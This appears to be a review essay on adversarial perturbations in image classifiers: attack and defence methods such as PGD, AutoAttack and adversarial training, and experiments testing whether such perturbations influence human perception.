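# Human robustness to small perturbations in sight and hearing, and whether machines can match it

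## Small perturbations and the argument from human perception

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, sound or other input, computed to make a particular system give a wrong answer. People often cannot see or hear the change. Such changes easily cause errors in neural networks, the trained models behind nearly all current image and speech recognition, and more than ten years of work has reduced the problem but not solved it. Human perception does not appear to have the same weakness. Many researchers infer that perception can be stable under such changes, and that engineers could build this stability into machines. This inference depends on evidence that human perception is stable, which is hard to get.

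In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the effect in image classifiers and called the altered images "adversarial examples". They had expected a good classifier to ignore tiny changes, reasoning that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". To test this, they took a correctly classified image and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would make the network output a chosen wrong label. It worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of image recognition, labelled a set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

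Random changes do far less harm than changes computed to cause errors. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with computed changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified. The computed changes also caused errors in other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit images, computed changes against one, enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel and tested the altered images on the other. It misclassified 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same strength. An attack computed on one system and tried on another is called a transfer attack, while a white-box attack is computed with full knowledge of the target system.

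### How large is a small change?

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. A photograph from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 at the size most networks take. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to these numbers. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest $\delta$ an attacker may use, and researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways:

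- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image, each by at most eight brightness steps.
- The L2 norm is the total length of the change: square all the individual changes, add them up and take the square root.

If all $n$ values change by the full $\varepsilon$, the L2 length of the perturbation is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 therefore limits the L2 length to 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74, and the usual budget of 4/255 on ImageNet limits it to 0.0157 × 388 = 6.1. The reverse does not hold. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could use nearly all of it to change three values from black to full brightness, which would far exceed an L∞ budget of 8/255.

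Neither norm tracks perception closely. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values, but the photograph looks the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the L∞ budget as a proxy for visual similarity and left more complete measures to later research. Most of the field still uses this proxy.

### Why tolerance of noise is not tolerance of an attack

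Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even the simplest classifiers have this weakness if the input has many values. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, $w \cdot x$, so a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the score by $w \cdot \delta$. The most damaging perturbation within an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ moves every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. If there are $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of values even though the change to each one stays tiny.

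Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of its score, and has 150,528 weights, each either +0.01 or −0.01. With a budget of 4/255, each input value can shift the score by up to 0.01 × 4/255, or about 0.000157. An attacker who knows the weights can make all these shifts point the same way and move the score by about 23.6. If coin tosses decide the sign of each change instead, the shifts mostly cancel, and the typical total is 0.000157 × √150,528, or about 0.06. The attacker's perturbation therefore moves the score 388 times as far as a typical random one, although the two are the same size in both norms.

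By the standard conversion of scores into probabilities, a score of 5 means more than 99% confidence. The attack changes that score to −18.6, which means near-certainty in the wrong class. Random signs would have to land about 82 standard deviations from their average just to reduce the score to 0. Nobody will ever see that happen, however many noisy images they try, so a classifier that passes every test with random noise can still be fooled by the first attack.

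Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the arithmetic on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits adversarially perturbed by up to 0.25 per pixel.

The linear explanation fits deep networks less well. Common deep networks behave as one linear function within a region of the input space and switch to another at the region's edge. If the linear explanation held literally, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that a line in the attack's direction crosses more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The MNIST figures show that the contrast between aligned and random changes persists in deep networks, but addition along a single straight line cannot fully explain it. Other explanations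 involve the features that networks learn or the geometry of their classes.

### Searching for the worst change

Someone attacking a deep network has no fixed list of weights to read signs from. The gradient takes its place. For every input value, it gives the rate at which the network's loss, a numerical measure of its error, would rise if that value went up a little. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the gradient's signs, which they called the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

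$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The attack starts from a random point within the budget. In each round it recomputes the gradient, moves every value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies $\Pi$, which moves any value outside the budget back to its limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

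Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still classifies correctly after the strongest attack anyone has found within the budget. True robust accuracy would cover every permitted perturbation, but there are too many to check. At 8/255, each value in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 permitted settings, so the image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, a number about 3,780 digits long. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, and a better attack can only lower the measured value.

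A weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is, and for years researchers tested their own defences with attacks they had tuned themselves. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered a fixed test called AutoAttack that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different measures of error, one attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, and one that tries random changes without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than published in all but two cases. For 13 of the models, the drop was more than ten percentage points.

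They offered AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, without claiming it was the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, shows each entry's AutoAttack figure beside the best figure known from any attack. The choice of attack still matters for recent networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined one large classifier that scores 79.7% on clean ImageNet photographs. At 4/255, it scores 63.9% under a 100-step PGD attack and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

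### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on inputs perturbed to fool it, labeled as the originals were. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack on MNIST and cut a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and its error under attack was 86.2%. As in the linear example, random changes nearly cancel, so training on them does little to prepare a network for aligned ones.

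Mądry and colleagues wrote the method down as a single problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change to a given image that raises the loss most. The outer part is the training, which chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. In practice, the two alternate. PGD perturbs a batch of images to attack the current network, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed batch correctly, and PGD then perturbs the next batch to attack the updated network. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss were small for every image, no permitted change could fool the network. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the robustness gained from adversarial training is an empirical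 result, not a proven one.

Robustness depended heavily on the quality of the inner attack. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step attack, at larger budgets, learned to resist that attack's narrow range of outputs but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class. A wide network on CIFAR-10, trained at 8/255, reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. An otherwise similar network trained in the ordinary way reached 95.2% on clean images, so the robustness came with a loss of about eight points of ordinary accuracy.

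A network made less sensitive in this way is called robust, but the term overstates what the method achieves. It ensures stability only against perturbations within one size limit under one norm, and only for some of the images.

### The argument from human perception

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, gave the argument its usual form. Brains had already shown that object recognition was possible before any machine could do it. If it were certain that the brain resists some class of adversarial examples, they wrote, that would be an "existence proof" for a similar mechanism in machines. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

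1. People keep their judgement of what an image shows under small changes that make networks give wrong answers.
2. So there is a way of classifying these images that small changes do not upset.
3. Human brains compute it.
4. Brains are physical systems that process information, so a machine could compute it too.

The move from brains to machines is probably the safest step in the argument. Goodfellow and colleagues made a related point about neural networks. A theorem guarantees that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any function as closely as one likes, including one that stays constant around each photograph. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a function, but it does rule out the objection that networks are inherently incapable of approximating one.

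*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a limit on how stable any classifier can be, including a person labeling pictures on a screen. If a class covers at most half of all possible images, most images in it lie close to some image outside it. For images of the usual ImageNet size with 256 brightness levels, the paper's formula puts at least half of the class within an L2 distance of about 4.7 of an image outside it. By comparison, two images of random noise typically lie about 158 apart.

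The argument survives this result, even though 4.7 is less than the 6.1 that an L∞ budget of 4/255 can add up to. The nearby image of another class may differ sharply at a few pixels, a visible change that the L∞ budget rules out. The theorem also counts every pattern of pixels that belongs to the class. Photographs are a vanishing share of those patterns, and all of them could lie well inside the class boundary. The theorem does rule out a perceiver, human or artificial, whose judgement of every conceivable image survives every small change, but the argument requires only that judgements of photographs survive inconspicuous changes.

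The problem with the argument is its premise about people. Salvatore and colleagues qualify it, writing that networks are nowhere near as robust as human vision, or at least that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. These are very different claims. When a person still sees a panda in an image altered to fool a network, only a transfer attack has failed. Nobody can run a white-box attack on a person. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, list the obstacles: human responses vary at random from one occasion to the next, they depend on what the person saw before, and a brain supplies no gradients.

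A network can seem much more robust when the perturbations are computed on another network than when they are computed on the network itself. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images and 86.0% under PGD perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained copy. A researcher who had only that test would have called it practically immune. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% under perturbations computed on a separate robust copy, and to 45.8% under a white-box attack, which uses the network's own parameters. Testing people on images made to fool machines is comparable to the first of these tests, and no one has measured how people perform under the equivalent of a white-box attack.

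Wichmann and Geirhos nevertheless think the premise is true, and have stated it in a form that could be refuted. A standard network will label a photograph of bananas a crocodile after changes of at most 0.01 to each pixel value. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of that size would make a person see a crocodile in the photograph. They accept that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether this is true. Optical illusions and pictures that are ambiguous or hard to classify do not settle the question either way, because they are not photographs that people classify correctly until someone alters them slightly.

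Loose definitions of an adversarial example can also make the premise true by definition. Elsayed and colleagues warn against two of them. One defines it as an image on which a machine departs from human judgement, so people can never be fooled, because their judgement is the standard. The other defines it as an image with a change that people cannot perceive, which also rules out fooling people, since anyone who changes their answer has perceived something. For the premise to be a claim that could be false, an adversarial example has to be defined as a small change that causes a mistake, judged against the original image's label, whether or not the change is visible.

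Some experiments provide partial evidence. Altered images shown very briefly have measurably affected people's choices. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) computed attacks directly on the activity of neurons in primates, which is about as close as anyone has come to a white-box attack on a brain.

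### Rejection and hurdles

A system can withstand an attack for two reasons. It may have built-in rejection, meaning that its computation is stable enough that no perturbation within the budget changes its answer. Or it may have a hurdle, which makes harmful perturbations harder to find but doesn't eliminate them. The argument from human perception is about rejection, but most defences proposed for machines turned out to be hurdles.

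Gradient masking is the hurdle with the longest record. The defence hides or scrambles the gradients that attacks follow, sometimes by design. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a network in which each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the input alters which activations survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient gives attacks no useful direction. Masking can also be accidental. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network whose scores were so large that nearly every entry in the computed gradient rounded to zero, leaving PGD with nothing to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's answers, gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

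Randomness also hides the gradient, because each measurement of it reflects one random draw. Input filtering cleans or re-encodes the image before it reaches the network to try to remove the perturbation, often using an operation that has no gradient. Other defenses keep the network's weights secret, but transfer attacks were known from the beginning to get around this.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to get past the other defences. A filter returns an image close to the one it received, so the attacker runs the filter as normal but computes the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Some defences feed an image through a long loop of repeated computation, in which gradients vanish or explode, and here the attacker rewrites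 the problem in other variables so that it no longer includes the loop. These are adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack removes the obstacle to finding harmful perturbations, so it can distinguish a defence that only hid them from a system that is stable because of what it computes. Robust accuracy collapses in the first case, while in the second, knowing the design gives the attacker nothing extra to find.

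Athalye and colleagues applied this to nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted for 2018, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and the other partly. One, which randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs before classifying them, fell to 0% accuracy. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used forms of adversarial training. The network Mądry and colleagues trained kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of about 8/255, close to what they had reported.

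Similar failures came before and after this episode. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe how an earlier method, defensive distillation, went from state of the art to broken within a year. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test by their own inventors, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen of these defences and bypassed them all without new techniques. The inventors had mostly reused attacks that had beaten some previous defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate fitting an attack to a defence. This limits what a fixed test such as AutoAttack can establish.

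Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masked gradients. One is that random guessing finds harmful perturbations that a gradient attack misses. Another is that an attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it. A third is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, the attacker can simply replace the image, so any failure is a fault in the attack. These checks can expose a defense that only obstructs the attack, but passing them does not prove that the model is robust, because one successful attack would refute that claim and the defender has to show that none is possible.

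Szegedy and colleagues already described the basic proof of this kind, which bounds how much each layer of a network can enlarge a change to its input. If the product of the bounds is small enough, no harmful perturbation exists and no search is necessary. For AlexNet, the bounds on the eight layers multiply to about 790,000. If the correct class led by 10 points, that would guarantee safety only against changes with an L2 length of some six millionths. This shows how far an ordinary network is from provably rejecting small perturbations. The bound is too loose to show that AlexNet is fragile, although attacks have shown that it is. Later methods of proof give much tighter bounds, but in 2020 Croce and Hein still judged them uncompetitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large perturbations were allowed.

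The same distinction applies to people. Wichmann and Geirhos found random variation and missing gradients among the obstacles to attacking human vision, and in a machine both would count as hurdles. Human stability may rest on more than hurdles, and the size of the gap between people and ordinary networks is some reason to think so. But showing people images computed on a network means running a fixed attack against an undocumented defence, and when researchers have tested machines that way, they have repeatedly mistaken a hurdle for rejection.

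## People shown images altered to fool machines

A transfer attack works best when the system under attack handles images much as the source network does. Elsayed and colleagues wanted to know whether such an attack could work on people, so they tried to make the networks and people process images more similarly. They made the networks blur images roughly as the eye does and gave people very little time to look.

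### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues computed each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. They also added a layer to the front of each network to imitate the retina. The eye resolves fine detail only in about the central five degrees of the visual field, and the images in the experiment spanned 14 degrees, so the layer blurred each image more strongly towards its edges. They set the amount of blur using measurements of acuity in macaques and the viewer's distance from the screen. With this layer in place, the optimiser gained little from detail that a person could not see.

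The perturbation budget was 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, and people could see the changes. The researchers wanted them large enough that they might affect people, but small enough that anyone with time to look would still name the original class.

Thirty-eight people took part. On each trial they fixed their eyes on a cross, saw an image for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), and then saw ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called a mask, interrupt further processing of the image. People then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, choosing between dog and cat, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. At this speed they made mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small effect from altering the images could show up in the error rate. The short exposure also left less time for later stages of the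 visual system to send signals back to earlier ones, which the networks could not do.

In case the perturbations caused errors just by degrading the image, the researchers ran a control in which they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its image. A flipped perturbation has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the image. On two networks outside the original ten, the flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the unflipped ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

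People made more errors when the perturbations were the right way up than with the flipped control. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed the same data and put the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the adversarial perturbation than with the flipped one in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and task, as most people did more than one of the three tasks.

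A second test gives better evidence that the perturbations carried information about a particular class. The researchers took an image that belonged to neither class, such as an airplane, and perturbed it towards "dog" or "cat" with a slightly larger budget of 40/255. People had to answer dog or cat, and because both answers were wrong, poor image quality could not favour either. People still chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three tasks, most strongly for spiders and snakes. The bias was clear among the faster responses but not statistically detectable among the slowest third.

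### What short viewing changes

Elsayed and colleagues reported that their perturbations generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. They gave two possible explanations. Feedback within the visual system may make people more robust once it has time to work, in which case engineers could try to copy it. Or people with unlimited time may still be highly vulnerable to perturbations that cannot be generated using networks without feedback, in which case the experiment used the wrong kind of attack to reveal that vulnerability.

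Both explanations assume that a person who only glimpses an image processes it more like a network without feedback. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) tested a version of this assumption on noisy and blurred photographs. They showed each image for between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds, followed it with a mask, and compared people's mistakes with those of ten networks. They measured error consistency, which is 0 when two observers' mistakes coincide no more often than their accuracies predict, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same images. If later processing separated people from networks, error consistency should have peaked at some short exposure, but it never exceeded 0.4, the level already known from longer exposures.

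Shorter viewing therefore made people worse at the task without making their mistakes more like a machine's, at least for noise and blur. This makes a simpler explanation of the 2018 result more attractive, one that requires no special role for feedback. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an altered photograph as containing a strong signal for its real class and a weak one for the target class. A brief view weakens the strong signal, so the weak one changes more decisions. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give a related warning in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, based on a visual reasoning task that other researchers had thought required feedback but that may not have.

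Extra time doesn't entirely remove the effect. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 new people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with the same perturbations flipped upside down. They concede that obstruction could explain some of this difference. At 32/255, a perturbation aligned with the image may cover details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one covers less important details.

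Human accuracy thus depends on viewing time, so any comparison between people and a network on altered images should state how long people had. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* (2025) reports the same dependence for images with altered colour, blur or noise. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, 19 people had 2.5 seconds to view each image, about forty times the exposure in the 2018 experiment.

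### Two altered images and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues weakened the influence of a photograph's real class by showing people two altered versions of it side by side and asking which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions had the same original content, so that content could not decide the answer. People did not have to hurry, because the images stayed on the screen until they chose. Pixel values could change by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255, a range that includes the sizes commonly used against machines.

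They ran this design in three forms, with nearly 400 people in each, because each form left a different loophole:

- In the first, both images came from a photograph of the named class. One perturbation made networks more confident of that class and the other made them less confident. The question is natural (which of these cats is more cat-like?), but people could have answered by choosing the sharper picture.
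- In the second, the photograph belonged to another class. One version had a perturbation towards the named class and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right. This matches the size and texture of the two changes, but the aligned one distorted the image more visibly. A separate control indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.
- In the third, the two perturbations aimed at different classes, such as cat and truck. In some blocks the question was which image looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. The same pair drew different answers to the two questions, which a general preference for sharper or more distorted pictures cannot explain. The price was an odd question, since the photograph might show an omelette.

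In all three forms, people chose the image that the networks' scores predicted more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Averaged over the budgets, the bias was 3 to 5 percentage points in the first form and 5 to 7 points in the other two. It grew with the budget, appeared for every target class, and was statistically reliable even at 2/255. At that budget in the third form, people chose the predicted image on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to compute the perturbations.

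Elsayed and colleagues had correctly suspected that the perturbation budget could be much smaller. They had also suspected that the artificial retina was important for affecting people, but it turned out not to be essential, since Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliably strong increase in bias from adding it.

### How a bias differs from a changed percept

A result of 52% can be beyond reasonable doubt and still be far too small for any participant to notice. Each person judged 96 pairs, plus a few with obvious answers to check attention. If the 96 pairs were spread evenly over the four budgets, each person judged 24 at 2/255. Someone who guesses every time will choose the predicted image 12 times on average, give or take about 2.4. A true rate of 52% raises the average to 12.5, a difference too small to detect in one person's answers. Averaging over 389 people reduces the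 chance variation from 2.4 choices to about 0.12, and the extra half choice is nearly four times that.

The 52% average doesn't show what happened on individual trials. Every choice may have leaned very slightly towards the predicted image, or the perturbation may have settled 4 choices in 100 while people guessed the other 96, half of them in the predicted direction. A few unusually effective images probably don't explain the result, because the bias was spread across images in roughly a bell curve in almost all the conditions the researchers checked.

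None of these possibilities requires anyone to have seen a cat. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024), Elsayed and Mozer report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary and that people still saw the original object clearly. Psychologists have long known that people can act on signals too weak for them to be confident about or even notice. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people one altered image at a time and asked them to identify it, they made relatively few errors even at a perturbation size of 16/255, whereas an ordinary network under attack no longer assigns the image to its original class.

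In the side-by-side experiments, no answer could be wrong, because both images had the same original label and participants only had to say which one looked more like the named class. The experiments show that human vision registers the perturbations and responds to some of their content, but not that the perturbations make people misidentify images. These results do not refute the crocodile conjecture. A budget of 2/255 is about 0.008, just inside the conjecture's limit of 0.01, and at that size people slightly favored one picture over the other while still seeing both correctly.

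The result rules out the simplest explanation of human stability, that small perturbations never get past the eye. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) had suggested that people might ignore perturbations because of limits on acuity and contrast sensitivity. That is certainly true of the smallest ones. In the best-known example, a panda that a network labels a gibbon, the change is often too small to alter any pixel on an ordinary monitor. But at 2/255, some of the signal evidently reaches the stages of vision that inform people's choices. If people are stable at that size, later processing must give the signal little weight.

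### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can work out how a network labelled an image that fooled it. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. About 1,800 people took part online in eight experiments. Four of the experiments used 48 "fooling images". An algorithm had evolved these patterns until AlexNet confidently labelled them as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. The other four experiments used coloured static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise near one corner, and computer models of objects with an adversarial surface texture.

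In every experiment, between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. The share was still 90% when participants answered the question "What is this?" by choosing from 48 labels, instead of playing the guessing game.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to the measure of agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random will match the machine once on average. The original method counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those with exactly one. Random guessing would produce two or more matches 26% of the time and exactly one 37% of the time, so the method would show 45% agreement by chance alone. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people chose the machine's label.

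| Images | Choices offered | People above chance, from Zhou and Firestone | Mean agreement, from Dujmović and colleagues | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
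| Coloured static | 8 images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noise patch | 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Both columns are correct. The first shows that agreement above chance is widespread, and the second shows that it is mostly modest. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels matched the machine on half the images or more. A few images accounted for much of the agreement. One fooling image for "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, while 21 of the 48 images drew agreement at or below chance.

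### Answer options and the choice of images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were eliminating labels by colour or rough shape. For example, an image of a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano is easy to label when the alternatives are random objects, but much harder when they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. In their first experiment, people shown ten fooling images chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random, and 28.5% of the time when the researchers picked labels that shared some visible feature with the image. Chance was 25%. The network had chosen each label from a thousand options with more than 99% confidence.

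Zhou and Firestone had anticipated this problem and tried to address it by offering the machine's second choice as the alternative. But when a network gives its first choice 99% confidence, its second choice gets at most 1%, and there is no reason to expect that label to be the one people find most tempting.

The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. The algorithm had produced five fooling images for each object, and the network classified them all with similar confidence. In the second experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used either the image that an earlier group had judged most like the object or the one judged least like it. People agreed with the network well above chance on the first set and below chance on the second. If people and the network recognized objects by the same features, agreement should have been above chance on both sets.

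In their third and fourth experiments, they looked for images on which agreement disappears. Agreement fell to chance for noise-like images made to fool a digit classifier and for new coloured static made to fool two ImageNet networks. People did not beat chance on any of the static images.

Attacks often fail to transfer even between two networks, so an attack's failure on people need not mean that people see differently from networks. To address this, the fifth experiment used 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks gave the same confident answer. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on these images more than 90% of the time. When the alternative labels were competitive, a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time, which was below chance. People agreed with one another more than with the networks.

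These results are strong evidence against the idea that people and networks interpret such images in the same way. They are weaker evidence about small perturbations, because a fooling image has no original class for a person to recognize, and the patches and textures in the other experiments were plainly visible. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could find the gibbon in the altered panda. They also pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is one. People can tell the difference, which matters for every forced choice in this field, because a participant given only a list of labels has to choose one, as an ordinary classifier does. Offering "none of these" would let people report a resemblance without saying that the image shows the object.

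Differences in the task can also hide an ability that people and machines share. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) recounts the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, how well a system does on a test, and competence, what it is able to do. A person who fails to name the machine's label might not perceive the feature behind it, or might see the feature and consider it irrelevant. Dujmović and colleagues think the second is common, and point to attacks that change an object's colour or pose. People see these changes but still name the object.

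### Responses in the brain

If people register a perturbation but ignore it, their brain activity might show signs of it even when their behaviour does not. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) looked for such signs with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Fourteen people viewed 48 images in four versions: clean, altered by either of two gradient attacks meant to make a network answer "gibbon", or covered with random noise.

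The researchers measured how differently each brain area responded to every pair of images, giving a 48 × 48 table of dissimilarities, and compared it with the same kind of table built from the network's layers. For images altered by the gradient attacks, the tables from several visual areas resembled the network's table for clean images slightly but significantly. The brain tables for clean and noisy images did not. Han and colleagues concluded that early visual cortex may represent adversarial perturbations differently from random noise. This evidence is tentative at best, because the correlations were small and the method found no resemblance between brain and network on clean photographs, which leaves little basis for interpreting one on altered photographs.

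People scored 97.5% on clean images, 97.7% and 96.6% on the two kinds of adversarial image, and 99.2% on noisy ones, with no significant differences in accuracy or speed. But they only had to report whether each image was in the same broad category, animate or inanimate, as the one before. Half of the images were human and animal faces, and a perturbation that made someone see a gibbon in a dog's face would not have made their answer wrong, because both are animate. A large drop in accuracy could have shown up on the other half, and none did, but the test was poorly suited to detecting a bias of a few points.

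Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, scanned the brains of three people, one of them an author, to compare responses to slightly perturbed photographs and noise-like fooling images. In all five visual areas they examined, response patterns for the perturbed photographs were more similar to those for the original photographs than response patterns for the fooling images were. This matches what people report seeing. AlexNet, by contrast, gave the fooling images the same labels as the originals and mislabelled the perturbed photographs.

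In the seven layers of AlexNet before the output, the fooling images never resembled the originals more than the perturbed photographs did. They did so only at the output. Similar internal responses, in a brain or a network, therefore do not guarantee a stable answer. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels should produce similar activity in early visual areas whether or not the system as a whole resists attack.

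### What a failed attack on people leaves open

The strength of these effects depends on the network used to compute the perturbation. In a fifth experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues computed perturbations with a budget of 16/255 on two kinds of network that had the same training data and nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet. One kind was convolutional, a design that resembles the visual system and applies small filters across the image. The other used self-attention, which lets every part of the image directly influence every other part. When people were shown one perturbation of each kind, both aimed at the same class, they clearly preferred the self-attention version as the better likeness of that class. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with this difference.

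Only the source of the attack differed between the two kinds of image, and this changed how strongly the attack influenced people. A measured effect on people is therefore a lower limit on what a perturbation of that size can do to them. The gap between 52% for people and 85.3% for a network reflects differences in both sensitivity and similarity to the source networks. Both faced a transfer attack, but the tested network had far more in common with the source networks than any person does.

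What can be concluded from a failure to fool people also depends on the images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 make people give wrong answers. In experiments with larger photographs, perturbations computed on ordinary networks seldom make an unhurried person name the wrong object. This finding is narrower than the argument from human perception needs, because a perturbation that would fool people may still exist within the same budget. Tests with sound leave the same possibility open. Computing the perturbations on robust networks is a more demanding test, because those networks' responses may be closer to human perception.

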